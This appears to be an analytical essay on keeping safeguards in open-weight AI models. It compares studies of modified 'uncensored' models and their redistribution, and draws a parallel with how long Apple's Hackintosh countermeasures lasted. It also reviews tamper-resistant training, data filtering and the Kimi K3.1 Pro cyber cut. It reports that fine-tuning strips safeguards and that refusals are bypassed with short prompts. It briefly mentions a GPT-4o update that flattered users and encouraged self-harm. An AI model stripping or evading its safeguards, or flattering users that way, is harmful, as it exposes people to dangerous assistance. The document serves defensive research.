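| | Lin and colleagues | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | early March 2026 |
| Method | links between models and datasets | keywords | keywords, then GPT-5 |
| Repositories | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Share compressed | 75% | 48% | 66% |

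The totals are closer than they should be, given that the three studies counted different things. Lin and colleagues included any model that lacked proper safeguards, even if it had never had any. Their most downloaded example, with almost 20 million downloads, is the first version of Mistral 7B, an ordinary release by a French company. It had no refusal training to remove, so it isn't a modified model in the sense used here. Most of the others in their top ten are also ordinary releases by companies or research groups, and the ten account for nearly half of the downloads in the study.

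The researchers mapped 17,104 models and the datasets used to train them, then trained a program to predict which models lacked safeguards based on what each was made from. For example, a model fine-tuned on a dataset of harmful answers probably lacks safeguards even if its description doesn't say so. On models with known labels, the program was right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for searching descriptions for keywords and 85% for asking one AI model to read them.

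These results call for caution about the other two studies, since one relied on keywords and the other added a single AI model's judgement. But they can't serve as error rates for either study. The AI model in the test was Llama 3.3, which is weaker than GPT-5, and the labelled examples were mostly clear cases, such as models openly described as uncensored and official releases advertised as safety-trained. Ambiguous models would be harder for every method to classify.

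*Uncensored AI in the Wild* has the most useful download data of the three. The repositories it covers belonged to 1,303 accounts and had 43.1 million recorded downloads, though about a tenth of the repositories had no download figure. For comparison, one ordinary model, the 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, had 38.4 million. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time.

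Five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty received 85.8%. Downloads are therefore concentrated in a few accounts, as 10a Labs found redistribution to be. The detailed results make clear that the 60% went to five accounts, but the abstract mistakenly attributes it to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65, and 10a Labs repeats the error.

The study is less reliable on downloads. It reports that compressed versions received about 4.4 million downloads, only 10.1% of the total, but it credits the largest account alone with more than 9.2 million, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the leading publisher of compressed copies. Both figures are unlikely to be right unless the account's uncompressed uploads were extremely popular. The study probably missed many compressed versions because it inferred compression from the labels on each repository. It also couldn't count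 downloads from other sites, such as the registry that many applications use, so it may understate the importance of redistribution.

### What 2.4 copies per original can and cannot show

10a Labs argues that redistribution keeps modified models available, because removing an original leaves the repackaged copies in place. Its main evidence is an average of 2.4 redistributions per original (8,164 redistributions and 3,471 originals).

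A single producer raises that average considerably. Its 192 originals drew about 1,800 redistributions from other accounts, or 9.4 each. For everyone else, the calculation is

(8,164 − 1,800) ÷ (3,471 − 192) = 6,364 ÷ 3,279 ≈ 1.9

The average also depends heavily on the three largest redistributors. Without their 4,205 copies, it would be

(8,164 − 4,205) ÷ 3,471 = 3,959 ÷ 3,471 ≈ 1.1

This assumes that nobody would replace the three accounts, which is doubtful when so much of the work is automatic and people are asking for it. Even so, the drop is large, given that there are more than a thousand accounts in all.

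We can't tell from 2.4 or 1.1 whether a particular model would survive a takedown. For example, ten modified models with 24 copies between them average 2.4 copies each, however the copies are distributed. If every model has two or three copies, all ten survive the deletion of their originals, but if one model has all 24, the other nine are lost.

If redistributors chose models at random, the share of originals with no copies would be roughly *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of copies per original and *e* is about 2.718. That is about 10% for an average of 2.4 and about a third for an average of 1.1. The real shares are probably higher, because redistributors respond to requests, and people request models they have heard of.

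One account may post the same model in several compressed formats, and a producer may post a compressed version beside the original. Each counts as a copy, but deleting the account removes them all. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that further modification works much better on uncompressed weights, so a compressed copy does not fully replace an uncompressed one.

The average doesn't include every copy. Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting platforms for their 11,598 models and found 3,826 (33%). Many smaller platforms copy models from the main site to fill out their own collections, so a model can remain available there even if no hobbyist has repackaged it. Counting private copies would raise the figure further, by an unknown amount.

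One could test this directly by listing the originals that have disappeared from the main site and searching for copies of each one some months later, but nobody seems to have published such a test. It would probably show that popular models survive and many obscure ones don't. Losing an obscure one may not matter much, because few people wanted it and anyone with the automated program and the developer's original weights can make something very similar.

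## How long Apple's technical countermeasures lasted

Modified copies go out of date, so the OSx86 community also had to keep up with Apple's new releases. From 2005 to 2019 it nearly always did, at first within weeks and later within days or hours. The longest delay, which involved the kernel in 2006, was probably due more to missing source code than to Apple's lock.

The table covers the changes that caused the most trouble, plus a few easier releases for comparison.

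| Apple's change | Date | Lag | What stayed broken | Did Apple aim it at hobbyists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer version (10.4.1), with a chip check | 6 June 2005 | about 9 weeks | PCs with older processors or other chipsets needed more patches | Yes |
| Developer version 10.4.2 | about 12 September 2005 | unknown | earlier patches | Reportedly |
| Developer version 10.4.3, requiring NX | mid-October 2005 | 18 to 40 days | PCs without NX | The stronger lock, yes; NX, unknown |
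| 10.4.4, with a new lock | 10 January 2006 | 35 days | PCs without SSE3 or NX, at first | Yes |
| 10.4.5 | 14 February 2006 | at most 14 days | the new kernel | Mostly routine |
| 10.4.6 | 3 April 2006 | at most 14 days for most of it | the new kernel, for about 29 weeks | No sign of it |
| 10.4.7 | late June 2006 | a few days | the new kernel | No sign of it |
| 10.4.8 | 29 September 2006 | about 4 weeks for the kernel | older processors, at first | No sign of it |
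| Leopard (10.5), requiring a newer timer | 26 October 2007 | hours | PCs without the timer needed an altered kernel | Unknown |
| Snow Leopard (10.6) | 28 August 2009 | none | AMD processors needed an altered kernel | No sign of it |
| 10.6.2, without Intel Atom support | November 2009 | uncertain | Atom PCs needed an altered kernel | Unknown |
| Mavericks (10.9) | 22 October 2013 | about 2 months on AMD | some older processors | No sign of it |
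| Mojave (10.14), without drivers for newer Nvidia cards | 24 September 2018 | no fix by 2019 | those cards | Probably not |
| Catalina (10.15) | 7 October 2019 | none on Intel, 3 days on AMD | little that was new | No sign of it |

The 2006 release dates are reliable. In *List of what runs on Intel Macs; Mac OS X 10.4.5*, Willis (2006) told an MIT mailing list on 15 February that 10.4.5 had come out the previous night. In *FYI*, Anderson (2006) circulated the changes in 10.4.6 on the morning of 4 April, and in *Apple 10.4.7 update addresses known cross-platform problems*, Griffith (2006) placed 10.4.7 in the last week of June. The lags between those three updates and the hobbyists' patches are less certain, because they come from the hobbyists' own site and from later histories. Most of the lags from Leopard onwards come from the same kinds of sources, and the writers of such histories may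 remember the quick successes best.

### The developer versions

Apple released its first Intel version of Mac OS X only to developers who rented a test machine. By 11 August 2005, a copy that could run on other PCs was circulating, according to BetaNews' *Mac OS X for Intel Leaked, Cracked* (2005).

OS/2 Museum's *How Apple Created Hackintosh, Part II* describes three obstacles hobbyists faced. Apple's operating system needed SSE3, which only some PCs built in 2004 or later had. It could start only from the disk controllers in one family of Intel chipsets. It also checked for a TPM. The first two obstacles were incompatibilities, and SSE3 took the most work to get around. The TPM check was the only real lock, and hobbyists eventually removed it by patching about five instructions.

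The August 2005 stories about the TPM were right about the developer machines. Singh's correction applies to the Macs Apple began selling in January 2006, when it replaced the TPM check with the keys in the System Management Controller. But the hobbyists in 2005 altered the software that consulted the TPM rather than defeating the TPM itself.

Apple seems to have placed this first lock deliberately. Only Rosetta, the translator that let Intel Macs run PowerPC programs, checked the TPM. But the desktop couldn't appear without a font server, which was a PowerPC program, so every machine needed Rosetta. By 10.4.3 Apple had converted even iTunes to Intel code, but not the font server. OS/2 Museum takes this as evidence that Apple left it that way on purpose.

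In September Apple sent developers 10.4.2, which reportedly dealt with piracy as well as bugs (MacRumors, *10.4.3 8F23 10.4.2 DTK seeded to developers*, 2005). A week later, Brockerhoff wrote in *TPM etc a follow up* (2005) that the existing patches didn't work on it and that he suspected Apple was using pirates to test its protection. He didn't have a test machine and called all of this speculation. Programs built for the new version also failed on the old one, but he considered that normal for an unfinished operating system. Apple replaced 10.4.2 within about five weeks, so hobbyists may never have bothered to finish a patched version.

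The replacement, 10.4.3, had a stronger lock and required NX. Later histories say that a hobbyist release at the end of October got around the NX requirement. But Hack In The Box's *Hacked OSx86 Updated to 10.4.3* (2005) reports that the new protections had prevented a full release, and that hobbyists had instead packaged parts of 10.4.3, such as a newer Safari browser, for people already running a modified 10.4.1.

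On 21 November, Engadget's *Mac OS X 10.4.3 for Intel cracked* (2005) reported that someone had got 10.4.3 running. According to OSNews, the method was the same as for 10.4.1. Apple had finalised its first build of 10.4.3 on 12 October and its last on 3 November, so the lag was 40 or 18 days, depending on which build the programmer had used.

### The first Intel Macs

Apple released the first version for the general public, 10.4.4, with the new Intel Macs on 10 January 2006. Many hobbyists believed Apple had been holding back its final protection until then, according to an OSx86 Project statement quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple’s Mac OS X 10.4.4 for Intel cracked* (2006).

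Predictions of how long Apple's protection would last varied widely. A commenter on the Hack In The Box story predicted 6 to 12 weeks. On the technology site Slashdot, one reader of RetrogradeMotion's *Intel Mac OS X Catches Up With Older Brother* (2005) predicted about a day, while another thought getting past the TPM would involve soldering.

Apple's countermeasures in Mac OS X 10.4.4 lasted five weeks. MacRumors' *Mac OS X 10.4.4 Intel patch for PCs* (2006) reported on 14 February that a patch was available, the first for an Intel version that Apple had sold to the public. The patch was preliminary and still required a processor with SSE3 and NX. Older PCs without these features therefore remained blocked, though Apple may never have intended the requirement as a countermeasure.

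Apple released 10.4.5 that same evening. According to OS/2 Museum, Apple had finalised the update on 7 February, a week before the patch appeared, so it was not the response it looked like. The Register's *Apple posts Mac OS X 10.4.5 update* (2006) describes an ordinary collection of fixes, compatibility changes and security updates. The next update, 10.4.6, was equally ordinary. Developers were testing it a week after 10.4.5 came out, and MacRumors' *Mac OS X 10.4.6 (Build 8I1102) Seeded to Developers* (2006) mentions about 50 improvements in areas such as graphics and synchronisation.

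Apple's own test machines also couldn't run 10.4.4 unmodified, because they used the older BIOS and 10.4.4 was built for EFI. Developers who wanted to go beyond 10.4.3 on these machines needed the hobbyists' patches. Apple presumably didn't mind, since it had only rented the machines out.

### Eight months with an old kernel

Hobbyists could install most of 10.4.5, 10.4.6 and 10.4.7, but they still ran their altered kernel from 10.4.4. They had no newer one until the last week of October 2006, more than eight months after the first patch. On 30 October, bitsoffish (2006) posted *10.4.8 with proper 10.4.8 kernel is out* on a forum for ThinkPad owners, saying that earlier copies of 10.4.8 had run on the 10.4.4 kernel. No other change before 2020 kept the whole community from using an important part of the system for so long.

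One possible reason is that Apple had stopped publishing the kernel's source code for Intel machines. In *8G1454 Sources*, Braun (2006) thanked Apple's staff on 21 February for posting the other Intel sources for 10.4.5 and asked whether they would ever release the kernel's. In May, an InfoWorld columnist claimed that Apple had closed the source because it feared pirates. MacRumors' *Intel (x86) OS X Kernel Becoming Closed-Source?* (2006) pointed out that the source had been missing since 10.4.3 or earlier, that Apple hadn't commented, and that most of the explanations were guesses.

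In *Delaying the xnu-x86 source release* (2006), Thaler, who had worked with Apple's security team, thought there was no evidence for the piracy theory. He suggested that the source might reveal unannounced Macs or contain code Apple had licensed from another company and couldn't publish.

Apple released the source for the 10.4.7 kernel on 7 August. In *Apple Opens Up*, Prabhakar (2006), Apple's open source product manager, expressed regret for the delay but gave no reason. According to a technical note that Thaler quoted, Apple had changed the kernel to publish it, and anyone who built it would also need modified kernel extensions. Thaler concluded that licensed code had been the problem. That is plausible, but the note is equally consistent with the code Apple moved being related to its lock.

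Whatever Apple's motive, the lack of kernel source code probably slowed the hobbyists down. *Cracking Intel OS X*, a mailing-list message from that May, argued that Apple could break a patched kernel with a small change in each update, but that with the source "it would take nothing to re-do the crack". The kernel that appeared in October was built from a modified version of Apple's source, whereas programmers had made the earlier ones by altering Apple's compiled kernel.

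But the missing source can't fully explain the delay. Programmers had altered the 10.4.4 kernel in five weeks without source, and they still took about eleven weeks to produce a kernel after Apple published the newer source. They may not have been in much of a hurry, since the old kernel worked tolerably well under each update until 10.4.8. Judging from the dates, I think missing source explains much of the delay up to August, and lack of need explains much of the rest.

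Apple then restricted access to the 10.4.8 source, which looked more like retaliation. By 28 October, days after the hobbyists' kernel came out, only registered developers could still get the source, according to *Apple pulls public Mac OS 10.4.8 source* (2006). In *Darwin 8.8 versions*, McRoberts (2007) recalled the Intel source appearing around 8 November, which may be when Apple put it back. Apple's reason for the restriction is unknown, and the hobbyists already had what they needed.

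Apple's lock hardly affected any of this. Engadget's *Run OS X 10.4.8 legally on any PC, kinda sorta* explained that the programmer who released the October kernel left out the key needed for the desktop because he thought publishing it would be illegal, so his version offered only a command line. But the keys were already circulating, and within days people were sharing complete copies.

### Breakages after 2006

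Leopard's kernel expected a High Precision Event Timer, which many older PCs lacked or had switched off. Hobbyists removed the requirement within hours of the release in October 2007. They could do this so quickly because they had been altering kernels from pre-release builds for months. Snow Leopard could run on suitable Intel PCs from the day Apple released it, because a bootloader that could start it had been available for two months. By then, imitating Apple's firmware had removed most of the work that each update used to require.

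The remaining trouble mostly involved hardware that Apple didn't use. In November 2009 the 10.6.2 update stopped the system from running on Intel's Atom, a cheap processor found in many of the small laptops that hobbyists had converted. No Mac had an Atom, so Apple may have dropped code it didn't need, though it may also have been reacting to the converted laptops. Programmers made altered kernels for Atom owners, who then had to wait for a new kernel before installing each update.

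AMD owners were in the same position, although their wait shrank from about two months for Mavericks to three days for Catalina. But the drivers for newer Nvidia graphics cards didn't work in Mojave, and hobbyists couldn't write replacements. Apple probably wasn't targeting Hackintoshes, since some owners of genuine Mac Pros had fitted the same cards and couldn't use them in Mojave either.

### How much of the time users were behind

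A two-week lag matters more if the vendor releases an update every month than if it releases one every year. One way to allow for this is to divide the lag by the time between updates:

share of time behind = lag ÷ days until the next update

Hobbyists had a patched copy of 10.4.5 within 14 days of its release. Apple released the next version, 10.4.6, 48 days after 10.4.5, so hobbyists lacked a patched copy of the latest version for at most 29% of that period.

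In the previous period, hobbyists were behind almost the whole time. The first patch for 10.4.4 appeared 35 days after its release, only hours before Apple released 10.4.5. Over the two periods together, hobbyists were behind for up to 49 of 83 days, or 59%. On the kernel alone, they were behind the entire time from February until October. The 29% figure is correct, but it covers one of the hobbyists' better periods and leaves out the kernel, which they couldn't update.

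A Hackintosh running 10.4.4 still worked after 10.4.5 came out, though it lacked the latest security fixes.

The measure also covers only the time until the first working version appears, and many users' problems began then. By this measure, the lag for the 10.4.8 kernel ended in October 2006. That December, MaloventEvil (2006) reported in *New kernel on 10.4.8* having spent more than a week on a ThinkPad and getting full graphics support only on an external monitor. The workaround was to keep two copies of the system.

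The figures don't include people who gave up either. *Cracking Intel OS X* predicted that if a patched system was hard enough to maintain, people who liked it would "throw in the towel and buy a mac". Some did, though nobody seems to have counted them. A countermeasure that a skilled programmer defeated in two weeks could still have succeeded commercially if it made the hobby too much trouble for enough ordinary users.

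### How hard Apple tried

OS/2 Museum argues that Apple meant the lock to be only strong enough that nobody could get past it by accident, so anyone running the system on a PC would know they were breaking the law. On this view, Apple could then avoid an endless technical fight that it would probably lose.

This doesn't fit 2005 well. Apple strengthened the protection at least once that year, probably twice, and replaced it completely in January 2006. In *Re*, Gallatin (2006), an outside developer, also wrote that Apple had intentionally made drivers for Darwin incompatible with the Intel version of Mac OS X. Hobbyists had been relying on Darwin for drivers that ordinary PCs needed. Still, Apple could have done this without intending to hurt hobbyists.

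The argument is much stronger for the years that followed, because Apple kept the same basic lock for more than a decade even though hobbyists already had the keys. Loeb (2005), in *TPM Hacks of Mac OS X for Intel Beta Prove Little*, expected individual applications to carry their own checks, which would have given hobbyists many more places to patch, but Apple did little of this. Apple could also have made customers activate each copy online, as Microsoft did with Windows. BetaNews' *Apple Ups Pressure on OS X Hackers* (2006) reported that Apple had no such plans, didn't even require a licence key, and preferred to trust its users.

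Apple knew about these measures and chose not to take them, which is better evidence that its lock was half-hearted than the fact that the lock failed. But it doesn't prove that Apple welcomed hobbyists. Apple's lawyers sent the OSx86 Project a takedown demand in the same week that BetaNews reported the company's restraint. Apple may have disliked Hackintoshes and still decided that stopping them wasn't worth annoying people who had paid for a Mac by requiring activation.

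The short lags from Leopard onwards therefore come from a period when Apple was barely defending its lock, and they show how quickly hobbyists could repair damage that was mostly accidental. The five weeks that 10.4.4 lasted are better evidence of how hobbyists fared against a vendor that was trying to stop them, although even then Apple had left the keys unprotected in every Mac.

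## Whether safeguards can be built to survive modification

Apple's most determined attempt at a lock lasted five weeks, and Apple could change the lock in a later update. The developer of an open-weight model can't change the safeguards in copies people have already downloaded. Refusals are a tendency in the weights rather than a separate lock, and anyone who downloads the model can change the weights. Researchers have tried two ways to make safeguards last. Tamper-resistant training tries to make refusals, or gaps in the model's knowledge, hard to reverse. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

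Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Researchers usually measure it by how many steps of further training the safeguard withstands. At each step, the training algorithm processes a small batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly. Steps measure effort rather than time, so they can't be compared directly with the weeks in Apple's case.

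### Training a model against retraining

In tamper-resistant training, the developer rehearses what an attacker might do. The developer copies the model, retrains the copy for harm, and measures how much harmful ability comes back. An algorithm then adjusts the original model so that the same retraining would recover less, and the cycle repeats many times. The algorithm also has to protect the model's useful abilities, because the easiest way to stop a model from relearning anything is to ruin it. The aim is to find the weights *θ* that minimise

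(average of *H*(*a*(*θ*)) over every attack *a* in *A*) + *λ* × *U*(*θ*)

*A* is the list of attacks the developer rehearses, and *a*(*θ*) is the model that one of these attacks would produce. *H* measures that model's harmful ability. *U* measures how much usefulness the original model has lost, and *λ* is the weight given to this loss.

As an invented example, suppose one candidate model would regain an average of 0.2 in harmful ability and has lost 0.3 in usefulness, while another would regain 0.6 and has lost only 0.05. The algorithm multiplies the lost usefulness by *λ*, adds the regained harmful ability, and selects the model with the lower total. With *λ* at 1, the totals are 0.5 and 0.65, so it selects the more resistant model. Raising *λ* to 2 changes the totals to 0.8 and 0.7, so it selects the more useful one.

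*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published by Tamirisa and colleagues in August 2024, introduced a much-cited early method for making safeguards survive modification. Later that year, Qi and colleagues tested how durable such safeguards were, with discouraging results. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left the method out of its experiments because it was expensive and delicate. The paper cites Qi and colleagues and a later benchmark as finding that the method held up poorly under further training and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

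Other defences have followed the same pattern. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people who invent a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers test these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. One step can use a dozen or more examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still a reason to distrust a defence that only its inventors have tested.

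The formula helps explain why outside tests go worse. The average covers only the attacks in *A*, so the training doesn't directly defend against any others. Someone with the weights can use different text, train for longer, or change the model without training it. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods each train against a narrow class of attacks, and that researchers have hardly begun to test them against others, such as merging models. Adding more attacks to *A* would help, but each one takes computing time, and the developer must finish the list before release. The attacker can then study the model and keep trying until something works.

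O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. If that is right, most safeguards that developers add after the main training run hide an ability without removing it, and an attacker only has to uncover it.

Results from 2026 haven't changed this picture much. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), published in May, reports that simple attacks can work against defences meant to withstand fine-tuning. In August, *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposed deceiving people who try to remove safeguards. It cites work from 2023 to 2026 on models designed to destroy themselves if someone retrains them for harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, cites research in which as few as ten further training examples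 broke leading "unlearning" methods. A year earlier, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, had put the figure at fewer than 100. The two figures come from different experiments, so the drop doesn't prove that the defences are getting worse, but neither figure suggests much progress. The November framework also mentions research on mathematically verifiable limits for AI models, but nobody has yet demonstrated such limits on a leading model.

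Developers could instead copy Apple more closely and tie a model to particular hardware. Casper and colleagues describe schemes that would let a model run only on certified secure chips, and others that keep the weights encrypted even while the model is running. Requiring everyone to use the chips would be expensive, and the encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. A model that people can't run independently isn't an open-weight model in the usual sense, so Casper and colleagues treat these schemes as possible stages on the way to a full release.

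They also accept that enough further training on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. A developer can at best make this burdensome, and even that may be impossible, since thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A heavy burden would deter most of the people who now modify models, many of whom publish only one. It would do less to limit the spread of copies, because one person can do the work and everyone else can download the result.

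### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering has the best results so far. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). They wanted some of the models to lack what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is facts about subjects such as virology and laboratory technique that are harmless in themselves but useful to someone planning a biological attack.

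To build the filter, they had another language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. They then searched the training text for documents that contained at least two of the terms. Their strictest filter removed all of these, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training run and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A less strict version used a second program to review the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

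Testing for ignorance was tricky because a model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest option. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

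The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by making two passes through the 24,453 documents used to build the filter. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models were still substantially resistant. Safeguards that the researchers had added to finished models failed after less than a tenth as much training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This matters because most fine-tuning has no harmful purpose, and a safeguard that disappears when a company adapts a model to its own documents protects very little.

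Filtering training data lasts longer as a safeguard because the model learns less about the filtered subject that an attacker could uncover. The attacker has to teach the model that subject, much as Hackintosh hobbyists had to write replacements for processor instructions their PCs lacked.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their own defence, and the history of tamper-resistant training suggests that outsiders may get worse results. But the team ran the same tests on the rival safeguards, so the comparison is probably fair even if others can't reproduce the figure of 10,000 steps.

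Ten thousand steps is also a small amount of training. It took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 if each rents for, say, $3 an hour. The attack's 300 million tokens were less than 1% of what the strong filter removed in the main run, which was about 42 billion tokens (8.42% of 500 billion) if the dropped documents were of average length. Most of those 42 billion were presumably harmless, and an attacker wouldn't need them all. Still, a well-funded group could train for far longer than the researchers did, and the experiment doesn't show how long the model's ignorance would last then.

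The study also does not show how a leading model would behave. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the biology questions, and they did not try to match the best models of that size. Larger models can learn more from each example, so they may learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether a model can infer dangerous facts from harmless ones.

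O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on falsehoods about the same subjects, on the theory that this would make them even harder to retrain than filtering alone. They had an AI model rewrite the documents, subtly in one set and drastically in another, and added the results to the data for the final phase of training. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biological vocabulary, which helped them guess.

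### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt.

How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. But finding the right paper is often the hard part. Experts are better than novices at searching for material in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no test on large ones. If so, a model with a search engine but little knowledge of the field would be less dangerous than a model trained on that knowledge.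 The difference may shrink as models can read more at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, accepts a million tokens in a single prompt, enough for about 160 average-length documents from the biology set.

Another safeguard, circuit breaking, partly covers filtering's weakness to supplied facts. It trains a finished model so that dangerous material disrupts the model's internal processing. In the same experiments, models with circuit breaking did badly on questions even when given the answer. Unlike filtering, however, circuit breaking is easily removed by further training. Combining the two gave better protection against several kinds of attack, but no model withstood further training and supplied facts together.

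### What filtering loses, and what it cannot reach

A filter that removes dangerous knowledge also removes useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little. In the final phase of training, their keyword search flagged 9.36% of documents, but the second program classified only 4.96% of all documents as dangerous. By that classification, nearly half of what the strong filter dropped in this phase was harmless. In the main run, both filters used only keywords.

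The finding that filtering did no harm to other abilities comes from tests that left out the subjects in which a filtered model is most likely to be worse. The researchers tested ordinary biology with school and college questions, but excluded virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the dangerous material. A vaccine researcher might notice the difference even if the general tests don't show it. They can compensate by putting the relevant papers in the prompt, but so can an attacker.

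Filtering also helps prevent only some kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering. It has done little to prevent simpler behaviour, such as producing toxic language or complying with harmful requests, and it has also failed on some narrow scientific topics. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish between helping to develop weapons and producing offensive text. A model needs a great deal of specialised knowledge to help with a weapon, but it can write an insult or a scam email using ordinary language, which developers can't filter out without making the model useless. Filtering therefore can't prevent much of what people now do with modified models, from sexual role-play to fraud.

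Programming is a harder case because it is both specialised and useful. Bengio and colleagues use it as their example of a conflict between safety and commercial value, since the coding skills that customers pay for also help with cyberattacks.

Filtering training data is also difficult in practice. The data comes in many languages, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. A developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. One attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective, according to a paper by Wallace and colleagues that Casper and colleagues cite. Developers seldom disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to say why this filter failed when the biology filter worked.

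### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, has tried something similar with hacking. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

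*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores from Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cut | 90.5% |

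Few developers train a second version of a model to measure a safeguard's effect, so the comparison between 90.5% and 81% is unusually informative. The safeguard doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. On this test, anyone who wants the best open-weight model for hacking would choose DeepSeek's, and by that standard Moonshot achieved its aim.

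The effect looks much smaller when compared with the improvement since K3. The score rose by 47.7 percentage points with the cut and would have risen by 57.2 without it, so the cut prevented about a sixth of the increase.

Outside testing, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, confirms how weak K3 had been. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Moonshot used a different test, so K3's similar scores on the two are probably a coincidence. But K3 was well behind in the summer, and three months later its successor could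 solve most of Moonshot's tasks despite the cut.

One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot kept. A model that can navigate a large program and work out why it crashes already has much of the skill needed to attack one. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Moonshot also seems to have made its cut late in training. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it probably kept what K3 learned about hacking in its main training run, and the cut mostly limited what it learned afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start, so we can't judge from their results how hard it would be to retrain K3.1 Pro. It could be much easier, because the model may need only practice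 and not new knowledge.

No one seems to have published a test of whether safeguards can be built to survive modification. The evidence so far concerns refusals. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its refusals.

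These figures give a rough idea of how much each safeguard contributes. Dombrowski and colleagues' measure multiplies test score by compliance. For K3.1 Pro with its refusals intact, it gives 0.81 × 0.003, or about 0.002. With the refusals bypassed, it gives about 0.81, and without the data cut it would have been about 0.90. The two numbers in each product come from different tests, so only the general pattern is meaningful. Refusals provide nearly all the protection until someone bypasses them, after which only the modest protection of the data cut remains.

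Moonshot had a reason to keep the cut modest. The company argues that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A deeper cut would have made the model less useful for this too, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

### Testing a model at its worst

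A developer can also avoid relying on safeguards by checking, before release, what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 by retraining its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful uses. It reported that even these versions did not reach its threshold for "high" capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that is right, it matters much less whether the safeguards in gpt-oss survive, because removing them would still not produce a highly dangerous model.

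The timing of such a test matters because a developer can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss, which is open-weight. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month from the main hosting site.

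Worst-case testing, like tamper-resistant training, is limited because the developer can test only the attacks it thinks of. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than any hobbyist, so its result is probably a fair guide to what hobbyists could have done with gpt-oss at the time, but a less reliable guide to what they will be able to do later. Casper and colleagues mention research in which fairly simple changes made models considerably more capable than their developers had advertised, and people will keep finding such changes as long as copies of the model exist.

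In the same year, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having high capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. As open-weight models approach that level, they will fail worst-case tests more often, and developers whose models fail will have to withhold the weights, retrain on filtered data, or publish anyway.

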